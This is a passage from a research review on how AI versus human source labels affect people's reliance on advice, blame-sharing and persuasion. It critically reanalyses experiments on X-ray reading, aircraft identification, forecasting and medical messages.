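### Reading X-rays

If the AI label had made wrong advice more harmful, the gap between physicians' diagnoses after right and wrong advice would have been wider when the advice came from CHEST-AI than when it came from Dr. Johnson. Gaube and colleagues found no significant difference in this gap (the interaction between label and accuracy) among either the radiologists (*p* = 0.39) or the other physicians (*p* = 0.11).

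But each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the radiologists made about 138 diagnoses with wrong advice under each label, if the groups were the same size. The 95% intervals are wide enough that wrong advice could have changed the odds of a right diagnosis more than twice as much under one label as under the other. The AI label may therefore still have added some errors.

A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same two kinds of label but gave only correct advice, so it can't show whether the AI label would have led to more errors when the advice was wrong. Physicians rated the advice higher when it was labeled as coming from an AI than from a human, whereas the radiologists in the earlier experiment had rated it lower.

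### Friend or foe

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports by far the largest experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether airplanes belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. Each recommendation was right or wrong at random.

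People changed their answers 23% of the time. They did so more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser was fully trained, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training.

The general preference for AI in one of the published regressions, an effect of 4.5 percentage points, is probably an artifact. The regression covers all 90,160 rounds, including about 10,000 in which participants received no recommendation and couldn't change their answer. If people changed their answers 23% of the time under both labels, the average across the 40,255 rounds with human advice and the 10,000 with none would be 18.4%. AI advice would then appear to have an effect of 4.6 points, even though the label made no difference.

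Horowitz and Kahn mainly measure how often people changed their answers, which combines people who dropped a right answer after wrong advice with people who corrected themselves after right advice. They also report that people with a little knowledge of AI changed their answers more often (about 25% of the time) than people with the least (20%) or the most (16%), and interpret the peak as automation bias. But they fitted this curve only to rounds with AI advice, so people with a little knowledge might have been just as ready to follow the human analyst.

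In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's wrong recommendation against the picture, their model predicts that cadets would follow it 8% of the time and the public 18%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that their training may be the reason.

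They calculated these error rates only for AI advice, but they report how often people changed their answers under both labels:

| | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Public | 12.1% | 11.1% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public no matter who was advising them, so their steadiness doesn't seem to have been specific to machines. They may have been better at the task, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The difference in following wrong AI advice remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

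Cadets responded much more to the adviser's training than to its label. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time for a fully trained adviser and 4.6% of the time for one still in training. Chance determined which recommendations were right under both labels, so the same data could show how often cadets followed wrong advice from the human analyst. That figure would be more useful here than any published figure.

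### Warnings about software flaws

The machine label seems to have made people accept less advice in an experiment reported in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 57 master's students in computer science to judge how likely attackers were to exploit a software flaw. Each student read eight shortened reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, each with a recommendation to rate the likelihood as medium or high. Half of the recommendations contradicted the center's own rating. The stated source was either "A. Milliband", an analyst with over 15 years of experience, or "HackHunter", an established algorithm with high accuracy scores.

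The odds that a student would disagree with a recommendation were 1.9 times as high under the algorithm label as under the analyst label, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.8. The model estimates a single label effect for right and wrong recommendations together. If that effect holds for the wrong ones, students made fewer commission errors under the algorithm label.

However, this result has a serious problem, because the design table for the first of the two student groups contains only four combinations of source, accuracy and official rating. The analyst is right about reports with a medium rating and wrong about reports with a high one, so the analyst always recommends "medium". The algorithm is right about high ratings and wrong about medium ones, so it always recommends "high". Students who thought that most of the flaws deserved a medium rating would have disagreed more with the algorithm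 even if they had ignored the names. Unless the second group had the opposite pairing, the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the advice itself.

The students rated the recommendations as about equally biased under either label, and the ratings passed an equivalence test with a margin of 20%. But they rated a recommendation about 0.6 points more biased, on a five-point scale, when they disagreed with it.

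### A chatbot and a researcher

The largest difference in favor of a machine comes from the wilderness-survival experiment in *Chatbots as decision aids* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023), in which people followed a supposed chatbot about twice as often as a human researcher. When the assistant challenged an answer and gave an automatic hint, people changed their answer 73% of the time for the chatbot and 47% for the researcher. When it gave no hint, the figures were 50% and 13%.

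The gap was widest when people had nothing to go on except the disagreement itself. This fits the idea that people rely on the source when they can't evaluate the advice. They could also have understood the challenge differently depending on who made it. They may have thought that a program had detected an error but that a researcher was testing how sure they were.

These figures include both corrections and new mistakes, because the assistants challenged answers regardless of whether they were right. Amiot and colleagues don't report the two separately, so the figures don't show how often people accepted wrong advice. In the chatbot group, people who changed their answers more often tended to think they had scored worse (a correlation of −0.56). The researcher's group showed no such pattern. But each group had only 24 people, and the two assistants wrote differently in several ways, so this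 is weak evidence that the machine label itself causes more errors.

### Accepting what one already believes

An average acceptance rate can hide a tendency to accept advice that fits one's beliefs. In the invented figures below, half of the advice fits people's beliefs, and people accept 40% of wrong advice overall under each label in both cases.

| Wrong advice | Case 1, machine | Case 1, human | Case 2, machine | Case 2, human |
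|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's beliefs | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Contradicts them | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the first case, people are selective whoever advises them. In the second, they are selective only with the machine, perhaps because a program seems neutral, which helps them justify a conclusion they already wanted to reach. To tell the cases apart, an experiment has to vary both the label and how well the advice fits people's beliefs.

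Researchers in public administration showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. In two studies they found no evidence of automation bias. In the second, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and people were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect didn't differ significantly between the algorithm and the human expert, which resembles the first case in the table. People would apparently make these errors with a human expert too, but the errors still matter because they fall on one group of teachers.

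*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers were similarly selective when they used a mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust. This is evidence against the idea that officers blindly obey a machine, but it doesn't show that they are choosier with machines than with colleagues.

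### Do people check less?

Skitka suspected that people make commission errors because they don't look at the other evidence. Dijkstra (1999) found signs of this in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*. Of 71 people who received incorrect advice from an expert system, 36 agreed with it every time. These 36 reported less mental effort than the other 35, found the cases easier and remembered less afterward. Dijkstra concludes that they "hardly studied the advice but just trusted the expert system".

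This conclusion is based on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion. According to the model, people examine an argument closely when they are willing and able to, and otherwise rely on simple cues, such as whether the source seems to be an expert. The label "expert system" is an obvious cue of this kind.

However, Dijkstra compared people who had behaved differently, not people who had seen different labels. Someone who was tired or bored would have made little effort, remembered little and agreed with almost any adviser.

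If a label does reduce checking, it should leave a recognizable pattern. Suppose that people who don't check accept all advice, while people who do check still accept 20% of wrong advice and 90% of right advice. If *k* is the share who check, then:

P(accept wrong advice) = (1 − *k*) + 0.2*k*

P(accept right advice) = (1 − *k*) + 0.9*k*

If 50% of people check the advice under the human label and 40% check it under the machine label, acceptance of wrong advice rises from 60% to 68%, but acceptance of right advice rises only from 95% to 96%. Less checking mostly increases acceptance of wrong advice, whereas a general increase in trust would be more likely to raise both rates noticeably.

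The students who screened résumés roughly fit this pattern. Under the AI label, they accepted 7 points more wrong advice and about 2 points less right advice. Perhaps they read the résumés less carefully when a program had already screened them. The HR staff accepted about 3 points more of both kinds, which looks more like a small difference in trust. These differences are too uncertain to support much of an explanation, and Cecil and colleagues don't report how much of the 45 seconds people used. They report that students who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as students who followed right advice rated theirs, so the students who followed wrong advice apparently hadn't noticed anything wrong.

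Few experiments have directly measured effort under different labels, and their results are mixed. Bogert's participants spent slightly less time on each photograph under the algorithm label. In the survival experiment, people took an average of 23 seconds to answer the chatbot and 30 seconds to answer the researcher. They expressed doubt in 15 messages to the chatbot and 61 to the researcher. But their messages to the chatbot were less than half as long, so they took less time to write regardless of how much thought went into them. People also asked the chatbot for hints far more often (56 requests against 18), so in one sense they searched for more information. They may feel freer to ask a program for help because they don't mind looking ignorant in front of it.

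Gaube and colleagues gave physicians an image viewer with tools for magnifying chest X-rays and adjusting their contrast. Some of the wrong suggestions were hard to recognize without these tools, so researchers could get a better measurement by recording who opened them under each label.

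## Does the chance to share blame explain whose advice is followed?

A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis can say afterward that it came from CHEST-AI or from Dr. Johnson. People may feel less responsible for a bad decision when they have followed advice, and others may blame them less for it. This explains why they followed the advice only if they did so in order to feel less responsible or escape blame. Otherwise, both could be side effects of a choice they made for another reason, such as trusting the adviser. Sharing blame can explain a label effect only if one label also offers more of that relief than the other.

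### Who can take the blame?

Presumably, a human adviser offers more relief from blame than a machine does, because a colleague can admit a mistake, explain it to the boss and lose a job over it. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, review the conditions philosophers have set for holding an agent responsible. The agent must cause the outcome, choose freely and be able to consider the consequences, and some philosophers add that it must be able to suffer from blame. A computer can cause an outcome, but it doesn't choose freely, weigh consequences as a person does or suffer from blame.

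Ordinary people are more willing to hold machines responsible. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite interviews in which 21% of computer science students held a computer morally responsible for wrongdoing. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found that people see even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, although they also strongly regard the assistants as tools. Active assistants received more credit than blame, so they may be better for sharing credit than blame.

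Concern about blame could also lead people to rely more on advice with a machine label. A manager who followed the company's forecasting system can say that they used the standard tool and didn't shop around for a convenient opinion. This defense only has to make the decision look objective, so it can work even if nobody blames the system. The responsibility account can therefore predict more reliance on either label, depending on whether people want someone to blame or a decision they can defend.

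The formula for the best weight on advice, from the section on what a label changes, shows how a wish to share blame could affect reliance. Suppose a person chooses the weight *w* that minimizes:

Error variance − *b* × *w*

Here *b* is the increase in error variance that the person would tolerate in order to hand the whole decision to the adviser. If the person's errors and the adviser's are unrelated, then:

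Chosen *w* = (own variance + *b*/2) / (own variance + adviser variance)

If both have a standard deviation of 20, a *b* of 80 raises the chosen weight from 0.50 to 440/800, or 0.55. So a person who thinks a colleague can share the blame but a program can't would follow the colleague more, even if they believed the two were equally accurate. A researcher who measured only reliance could easily mistake this for a low opinion of the program's accuracy.

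The idea that people take advice to share responsibility is older than most research on AI advice. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave people different amounts of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, then offered them advice. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Everyone took more advice from people with more experience than themselves. The experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments as on others, and Harvey and Fischer infer that they wanted to share responsibility when an error would be more serious.

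The inference is plausible, because a person who cares only about accuracy has no reason to change *w* when a judgment becomes more important. Doubling the penalty for every error doesn't change which weight produces the smallest errors. But people usually give advice too little weight, and they may use it more carefully when the stakes are high. Harvey and Fischer's judges could have given advice more weight on important questions because they were trying harder to be right.

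### Do people feel less responsible?

In *Do patients trust computers?*, Promberger and Baron (2006) asked people to imagine deciding whether to have an operation. People were more likely to follow a recommendation from a physician than one from a computer program. They said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they decided against it, and the physician's recommendation reduced their feeling of responsibility more than the program's did.

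In a second study, people wanted more say in the decision when the recommendation or decision came from a program rather than a physician. They also trusted the physician more to make a good decision. That trust is a separate reason to follow the physician, so these results alone can't show how much the chance to share responsibility mattered.

Kirchkamp and Strobel removed the difference in expected quality. In their experiment, students played a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money another receives. A player who decided alone could choose an equal split of €10 each or take €12 and leave the recipient €2. In other groups, two players had to agree on the selfish option. If either refused, everyone received €10.

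The second decision maker was either another student or a computer. The computer chose the selfish option as often as students had in earlier sessions, and players knew this, so they had the same reason to expect a selfish partner in both groups. When the partner was a computer, another student received its earnings but had no vote. After choosing but before learning the outcome, players rated how responsible they felt for it from 0 to 100.

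Players who shared the decision with a human felt 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone. Players who shared it with a computer felt about 2 points less responsible than those who shared it with a human, with a 95% interval from roughly 9 points less to 4 points more. These results therefore don't support the idea that people feel much more responsible when their partner is a machine. Guilt differed by about one point between the human and computer groups, though that estimate is less precise.

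One rating did favor the human partner. Players in the computer group felt 19 points more responsible for the *other decision maker's* earnings than players with a human partner did. However, the student who received those earnings had no vote in the computer group, so the player had more actual responsibility for that person.

Selfish choices were most common with a human partner, less common with a computer and least common when players decided alone. This is the order one would expect if people could shift some blame to a computer and more to a person, but none of the differences was significant. With about 61 decision makers in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. An earlier version, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", but the journal version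 (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reports none. Both versions report only a small, nonsignificant effect on choices.

Kirchkamp and Strobel's players shared a vote and received no advice, and a vote may spread responsibility more evenly than a recommendation does. The kind of decision may matter too. In a study described in Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, managers imagined working with either an AI or a human colleague. Their sense of responsibility differed between the two only when the scenario involved a breach of ethical norms. The article's explanation is that managers can't instinctively spread blame to an AI as they can to a colleague. In other experiments on teams of people and AI, respondents avoided blaming the AI for an error even when they had done nothing wrong and had to take responsibility themselves.

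### How do observers judge people who take advice?

Someone who wants to avoid blame has to guess how a boss, a patient or a jury will react. In medicine, using a computer can harm a doctor's reputation even if nothing goes wrong. In a series of experiments published in 2007, people read about physicians who did or didn't use a diagnostic decision aid. They always rated the physician who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability. The participants in one experiment were 131 medical students, so the attitude was not limited to patients who knew little about such programs.

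Victoria Shaffer, who led a later study, told American Medical News (2013) that only the computer bothered people, who "didn't have a problem with the doctor not knowing the answer". She rejected the explanation that physicians seem less able when they need help, whoever provides it. She suggested that the computer might seem to intrude on the relationship between doctor and patient.

People can think less of a doctor's skill and still blame the doctor less for a mistake. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments on how people interact with machines, describes a study in which observers judged a physician's right and wrong decisions. When the physician had used an automated aid, observers rated wrong decisions less negatively and right ones less positively. A physician who is usually right would often lose a little praise and occasionally avoid some blame, which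 is worthwhile only for someone who fears blame much more than they value praise.

Chugunova and Sele describe an experiment in which people felt less anger about a bad outcome, and less enjoyment of a good one, when they had delegated the task to an algorithm instead of a human. Results on how others judge the person who delegates are mixed. Kirchkamp and Strobel summarize an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people could delegate a decision affecting someone else to a human or to an algorithm that behaved exactly as humans had. Impartial observers rewarded people more for delegating to the human, whatever the outcome. But in a later laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found that people escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. Observers may dislike the decision to use a machine and still find it hard to punish someone for what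 the machine then does.

MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that AI input made its users seem less responsible for racial bias.

According to *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, 2,000 American adults judged a physician who had followed or rejected an AI's recommendation of either a standard or an unusual dose. The American Council on Science and Health reports that participants found the physician most reasonable for following a standard recommendation and least reasonable for rejecting one. They also held the algorithm less responsible than the physician.

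So following the AI can protect a physician even though the AI takes little of the blame. This fits the idea that people look for a decision they can defend rather than someone to blame. But a physician who rejected the standard recommendation also departed from standard care, which would look bad even if no AI were involved.

Disagreeing with an AI may carry a legal risk in radiology too. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors considered a case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept the AI's findings, but jurors might be at least as hard on a radiologist who ignored a colleague.

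### Does holding people to account change their reliance?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students using an automated monitor made fewer omission and commission errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. If people follow advice to escape blame, accountability should make them follow it more, so this result is some evidence against that explanation.

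This is evidence against the simplest form of the responsibility account, but participants in the flight simulation had little chance to shift blame to the monitor, because accurate gauges were in view. Accountability probably made them check the gauges, as the effort account predicts when mistakes have worse consequences for the person who makes them.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Their aid was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

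Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who *felt* more accountable did make fewer errors, but that may be because careful pilots tend to feel more accountable. Pilots are also already accountable for their mistakes at work, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little.

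Sharing the work with another person doesn't necessarily help either. Skitka had 144 students perform the flight simulation alone or in crews of two, with both crew members responsible for monitoring events. On average, they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54%, and having a second person made no significant difference. If each crew member independently followed 54% of wrong instructions, and one member's objection was enough to stop one, crews should have followed only about 29% (0.54 × 0.54). Crews may have followed more than that because each member relied on the other to check. However, the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and both may have overlooked the same errors.

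Telling students that they *must* verify the monitor's instructions also had little effect. They followed 3.31 of the wrong ones, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could verify them, and the difference wasn't significant. Students who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59. Learning about these errors seems to have helped more than being formally responsible for preventing them.

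These experiments had only automated aids, so they can't show whether accountability changes the label effect. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) varied both the label and accountability. Participants estimated the value of a house, saw an estimate from either a website's algorithm or a real estate agent, and could then revise their own. Some needed the value to decide whether to sell the house, while others had to report it on a loan application, where they could expect someone to question it.

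When participants didn't know how accurate the adviser was, they gave the algorithm more weight for the loan application than for the sale. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people think of algorithms as unbiased and value objectivity when they report to others. In another experiment, some participants had the goal of being objective and others the goal of being accurate. The preference for the algorithm over the human was stronger among those trying to be objective.

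This is the best evidence that a machine's advice can be attractive because it is easier to defend. But a loan application differs from a sale in more than accountability. A borrower benefits from a high valuation and knows the bank will suspect exaggeration, so a valuation from an impartial source helps persuade the bank even if nobody will assign blame later.

The advantage also depended on whether people knew the adviser's accuracy rate. A high but imperfect rate increased reliance on the agent for both decisions, but it helped the algorithm less on the loan application. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny notice the errors such a rate implies and hold them against an algorithm more. An algorithm may therefore be easier to defend when its error rate isn't mentioned.

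### When a feeling of responsibility is a result of the choice

Promberger and Baron report that feelings of responsibility "partly mediated" people's tendency to follow the physician more. Researchers test for mediation by checking whether a label changes a belief or feeling, and whether the label's effect on behavior shrinks once they account for that change. If both are true, they often conclude that the label affected behavior through the belief or feeling.

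The statistical result can be the same even when the feeling of responsibility had no influence on the choice. In an invented example, 100 people receive a physician's advice and 100 receive a program's, and they decide whether to follow it based only on trust. Afterward, everyone who followed the advice rates their responsibility at 4 out of 7, and everyone who rejected it gives a rating of 6.

| | Physician label | Program label |
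|---|---|---|
| People who follow the advice | 70 | 50 |
| People who reject it | 30 | 50 |
| Average responsibility rating | 4.6 | 5.0 |

People given the physician's advice feel less responsible on average and are more likely to follow it. Everyone who rated their responsibility 4 followed the advice and everyone who rated it 6 didn't, so once the ratings are known, the label doesn't help predict who followed it. In a mediation analysis, responsibility would appear to explain the whole label effect, even though the ratings only reflected what people had already done.

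Promberger and Baron compared how responsible people would feel if they followed the advice and if they rejected it, which is better than a single rating of how responsible they feel for their choice. But trust could still explain both answers. People who think a physician knows best may feel less responsible when they follow the physician's advice because they think any sensible patient would do the same.

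Students answered Skitka's questionnaire after the task. Those who agreed more strongly that the monitor had let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more commission errors (correlation 0.66) and more omission errors (correlation 0.44). But a student who had let the monitor do the checking could truthfully agree with the statement without having wanted to avoid blame.

Responsibility ratings also fail to predict reliance in some experiments. In the Berlin loan task, people followed the human colleague and the AI about equally closely. If the capacity to take responsibility were a major reason for following advice, they should have followed the human clearly more closely.

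### Do people go out of their way to share responsibility?

A choice that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of a motive than a rating. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes a dictator game in which people divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, and about 35% did, although it made the experiment take much longer. Some may have wanted to distance themselves from a selfish decision, but others may have been curious about the chatbot or thought it would explain the payment better.

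People often prefer to delegate to a human rather than a machine. In Gogoll and Uhl's experiment, 73% delegated to a person and 27% to an algorithm that would behave the same way, so expected performance can't easily explain the gap. A wish to share responsibility can explain it, but so can a belief that it is disrespectful to let a machine decide what happens to another person. The observers in the experiment seem to have shared that belief.

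Advice to lie is another test, because it can give people an excuse to lie for money. In a large experiment, people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Advice that encouraged lying made their reports more dishonest, and the effect was about the same whether people or a language model had written it, and whether or not participants knew which. If a human adviser took more of the responsibility, human advice should have led to more lying than AI advice when participants knew the source.

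Nobody could catch an individual liar in this experiment, so participants had no punishment to fear. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a manager or a physician who expects questions from a superior would behave. It does suggest that when people only have to justify their behavior to themselves, a machine's encouragement can serve as an excuse about as well as a person's.

### How to isolate the motive

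To test whether people follow advice in order to share blame, researchers would have to vary how much blame the adviser can take and keep everything else the same. They could tell all participants that a superior will review their decisions, then tell half that the adviser must also answer for the advice and half that the adviser won't have to. Within each half, some participants would see a human label on the advice and the others a machine label. A named developer could answer for the machine's mistakes.

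Participants may expect an adviser who will answer for mistakes to take more care, which would make the advice seem more accurate. To prevent this, the researchers could tell participants that the adviser gave the estimate before a random draw decided whether anyone would hold the adviser to account. Accountability then couldn't have affected the quality of the advice.

The table gives invented weights of advice for three possibilities. In all of them, people think that the two sources are equally accurate.

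| What people want | Human, accountable | Human, not accountable | Machine, accountable | Machine, not accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| To share blame, and only a human adviser can take it | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| To share blame with anyone who has to answer for the advice | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If people follow machines because their advice looks objective, making the developer answerable may not change whose advice they follow. Experiments would then need to compare decisions that a superior will review with decisions that nobody will see. If people preferred the machine only when their decisions would be reviewed, that would suggest they are choosing advice they can defend.

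In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch ran an experiment much like the one in the table. Managers imagined running a business that made walking aids and had to forecast the next year's sales. They all saw the same recommended forecast, attributed to either a human marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. The recommendation came from a method that lags behind when sales are growing, as they were here, so managers who wanted an accurate forecast had reason to change it.

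If the final forecast was wrong by more than 10%, the management board would question the manager's competence and demand a written explanation of at least 200 characters. In half the groups, managers who left the recommendation unchanged did not have to write the explanation. Aschauer and colleagues call the adviser "blamable" in these groups. A smaller adjustment means managers relied more on the advice.

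| Average adjustment | No way to avoid an explanation | No explanation if the advice is unchanged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% | −2.29 points |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% | +0.81 points |

When the advice was attributed to the human expert, managers made smaller adjustments if doing so protected them from blame, and their forecasts became slightly less accurate. This protection had no such effect when the advice was attributed to the AI. Convenience can't account for the difference, because avoiding the explanation was equally convenient under both labels. Managers may have doubted that the board would accept the AI's advice as a justification, despite the rules.

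The contrast between the labels was 3.1 points and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.059). Aschauer and colleagues also conclude that managers in general rely more on blamable advisers, based on a significant effect in the same model. But the model includes an interaction between label and blame, with the human expert as the baseline, so that effect applies only to the human label. Under the AI label, managers adjusted slightly less on average when the adviser was blamable.

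The exclusions are a more serious problem, because they mean random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable. Of 225 managers, 82 were excluded for answering a comprehension question wrongly. That left 87 managers in the groups without an excuse and 56 in the groups with one, including 23 in the group with a blamable human, which produced the main result. If the groups started out about the same size, managers who had the excuse were much more likely to be excluded, and those who stayed may have been unusually attentive to the rules.

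Managers also relied more on the blamable AI if they felt comfortable dealing with such systems, which Aschauer and colleagues use as a measure of how socially competent the AI seemed. Those who reported high comfort adjusted the AI's forecasts by an average of 4.5%, compared with 6.9% among those who reported low comfort. Each group had only about 16 people. The managers rated their comfort after making their forecasts, so accepting the AI's number might have made some of them more comfortable with it.

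The experiment varied the consequences for the manager more than those for the adviser. Nobody said that the marketing expert would have to explain a bad forecast. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (Gazit, Arazy and Hertz, 2023), participants imagined deciding on an investment or a clinical trial and chose whether to consult a human or an algorithm. The researchers told some of them that the adviser accepted no responsibility, which came closer to changing the adviser's position.

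The disclaimer lowered the perceived responsibility of human advisers more than that of algorithms, which participants had already considered less responsible. Participants who thought the human adviser was more responsible were also more likely to choose the human, while the algorithm's perceived responsibility had only a small effect on their choice. Participants gave these ratings before choosing, so the choice can't have affected the ratings. The ratings could still reflect a general good opinion of human advisers, and answering questions about responsibility may have made participants consider it when choosing. Participants were also choosing whom to ask, and they might have treated the advice differently once they had it.

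A convincing version would need far more people than Aschauer and colleagues had. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two label effects would take about 470 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,900 in all, by the standard that Bogert and colleagues set for detecting a single label effect.

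## Does an AI label weaken written advice?

A numerical estimate gives people little to judge except its source. Written advice usually gives reasons, and someone who finds them convincing can accept the conclusion without caring who wrote it. If people read advice that way, a source label should matter less for written advice than for numbers. But a label could also change how closely people read or how they interpret the tone, so that a sentence that would seem frank from a doctor seems cold from a program.

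Writing style also hints at who wrote the advice. Readers may assume that a chatbot wrote neat, neutral paragraphs and that a person wrote text with slang or anecdotes. They may doubt a label that contradicts the style.

Advice is harder still to hold constant in a conversation. An experimenter can show everyone the same text under two labels, but when everyone talks to the same chatbot under two labels, its replies depend on what they type. People type different things to a program than to a person, as they did in the wilderness-survival experiment, so the same chatbot may give different advice under each label.

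### Medical advice and policy messages

The clearest case of an AI label weakening written advice comes from medicine. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Everyone read the same four exchanges, in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and received a reply. Depending on their group, they read that the replies came from a physician, an AI chatbot, or both together. ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted the replies and a physician had checked them, so only the joint label was true.

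In the first experiment, people found the replies more reliable and more empathetic under the physician label than under the AI label or the joint physician and AI label, by 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest difference. Someone from the physician group would give a higher reliability rating than someone from the AI group about 58% of the time. People rated the joint label no higher than the AI label alone. A second experiment, with a representative British sample, found the same pattern. People also said they were less willing to follow the advice when the label mentioned AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

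The labels didn't affect how easy people found the replies to understand, so the AI label didn't make everything about the replies seem worse. The empathy ratings are harder to interpret, because someone who believes that a program has no feelings may call its reply less empathetic without thinking less of the advice.

By contrast, labeling political messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The message was labeled as coming from an "expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or had no label. People rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and the message moved their ratings by an average of 9.74 points.

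Support rose about 1 point less under the AI label than under the human one, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The message therefore still persuaded people under the AI label, but the label could have reduced its effect by nearly a third. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded those who didn't believe it, the gap grew to 1.8 points and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.063). However, they excluded 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label.

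The experiments differ in ways that would make the label's effect smaller for policy messages. Gallegos and colleagues called both sources experts, whereas Reis and colleagues compared a chatbot with a licensed doctor. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies because few people had firm views on them, and their messages relied on facts and logic, which may persuade readers whoever the author is.

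### Bad arguments under a good name

A label does the most harm if it makes people accept bad arguments. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Participants saw the comments labeled as coming from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or they saw no label.

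| Stated source | Rating of comments with fallacies (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| None | 2.40 |

People rated the sound comments about equally under every label, at around 3.8, but they were much worse at telling good arguments from bad when they thought a human had written them. They also spent less time on the task under the human label, about 25 minutes instead of 28, or about six seconds less per comment. This looks like the lapse in checking that Skitka blamed for commission errors, but here the human label seems to have caused it.

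A less worrying explanation is that the higher ratings reflect politeness rather than bad reasoning, since people may hesitate to call a real person illogical. The size of the effect is also puzzling. Readers of a comment section would normally assume that people wrote the comments, yet those who saw no label were as strict as those who saw the AI label. It would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on a difference this large.

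Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, found no such advantage for a human author. They used ChatGPT to write misleading articles in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The byline named either "Alex Kennedy" or ChatGPT. Readers then rated statements such as one that lower taxes for high earners would help all of society. In two experiments with 1,223 people, the articles influenced readers under both bylines, and the difference between them was not significant.

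The published test statistics show that the ChatGPT byline had slightly *more* influence in both experiments. The pooled difference is about 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from just below zero to nearly 0.4. The human adviser was an unknown person with no stated expertise, so the authority account wouldn't predict much advantage for the human label.

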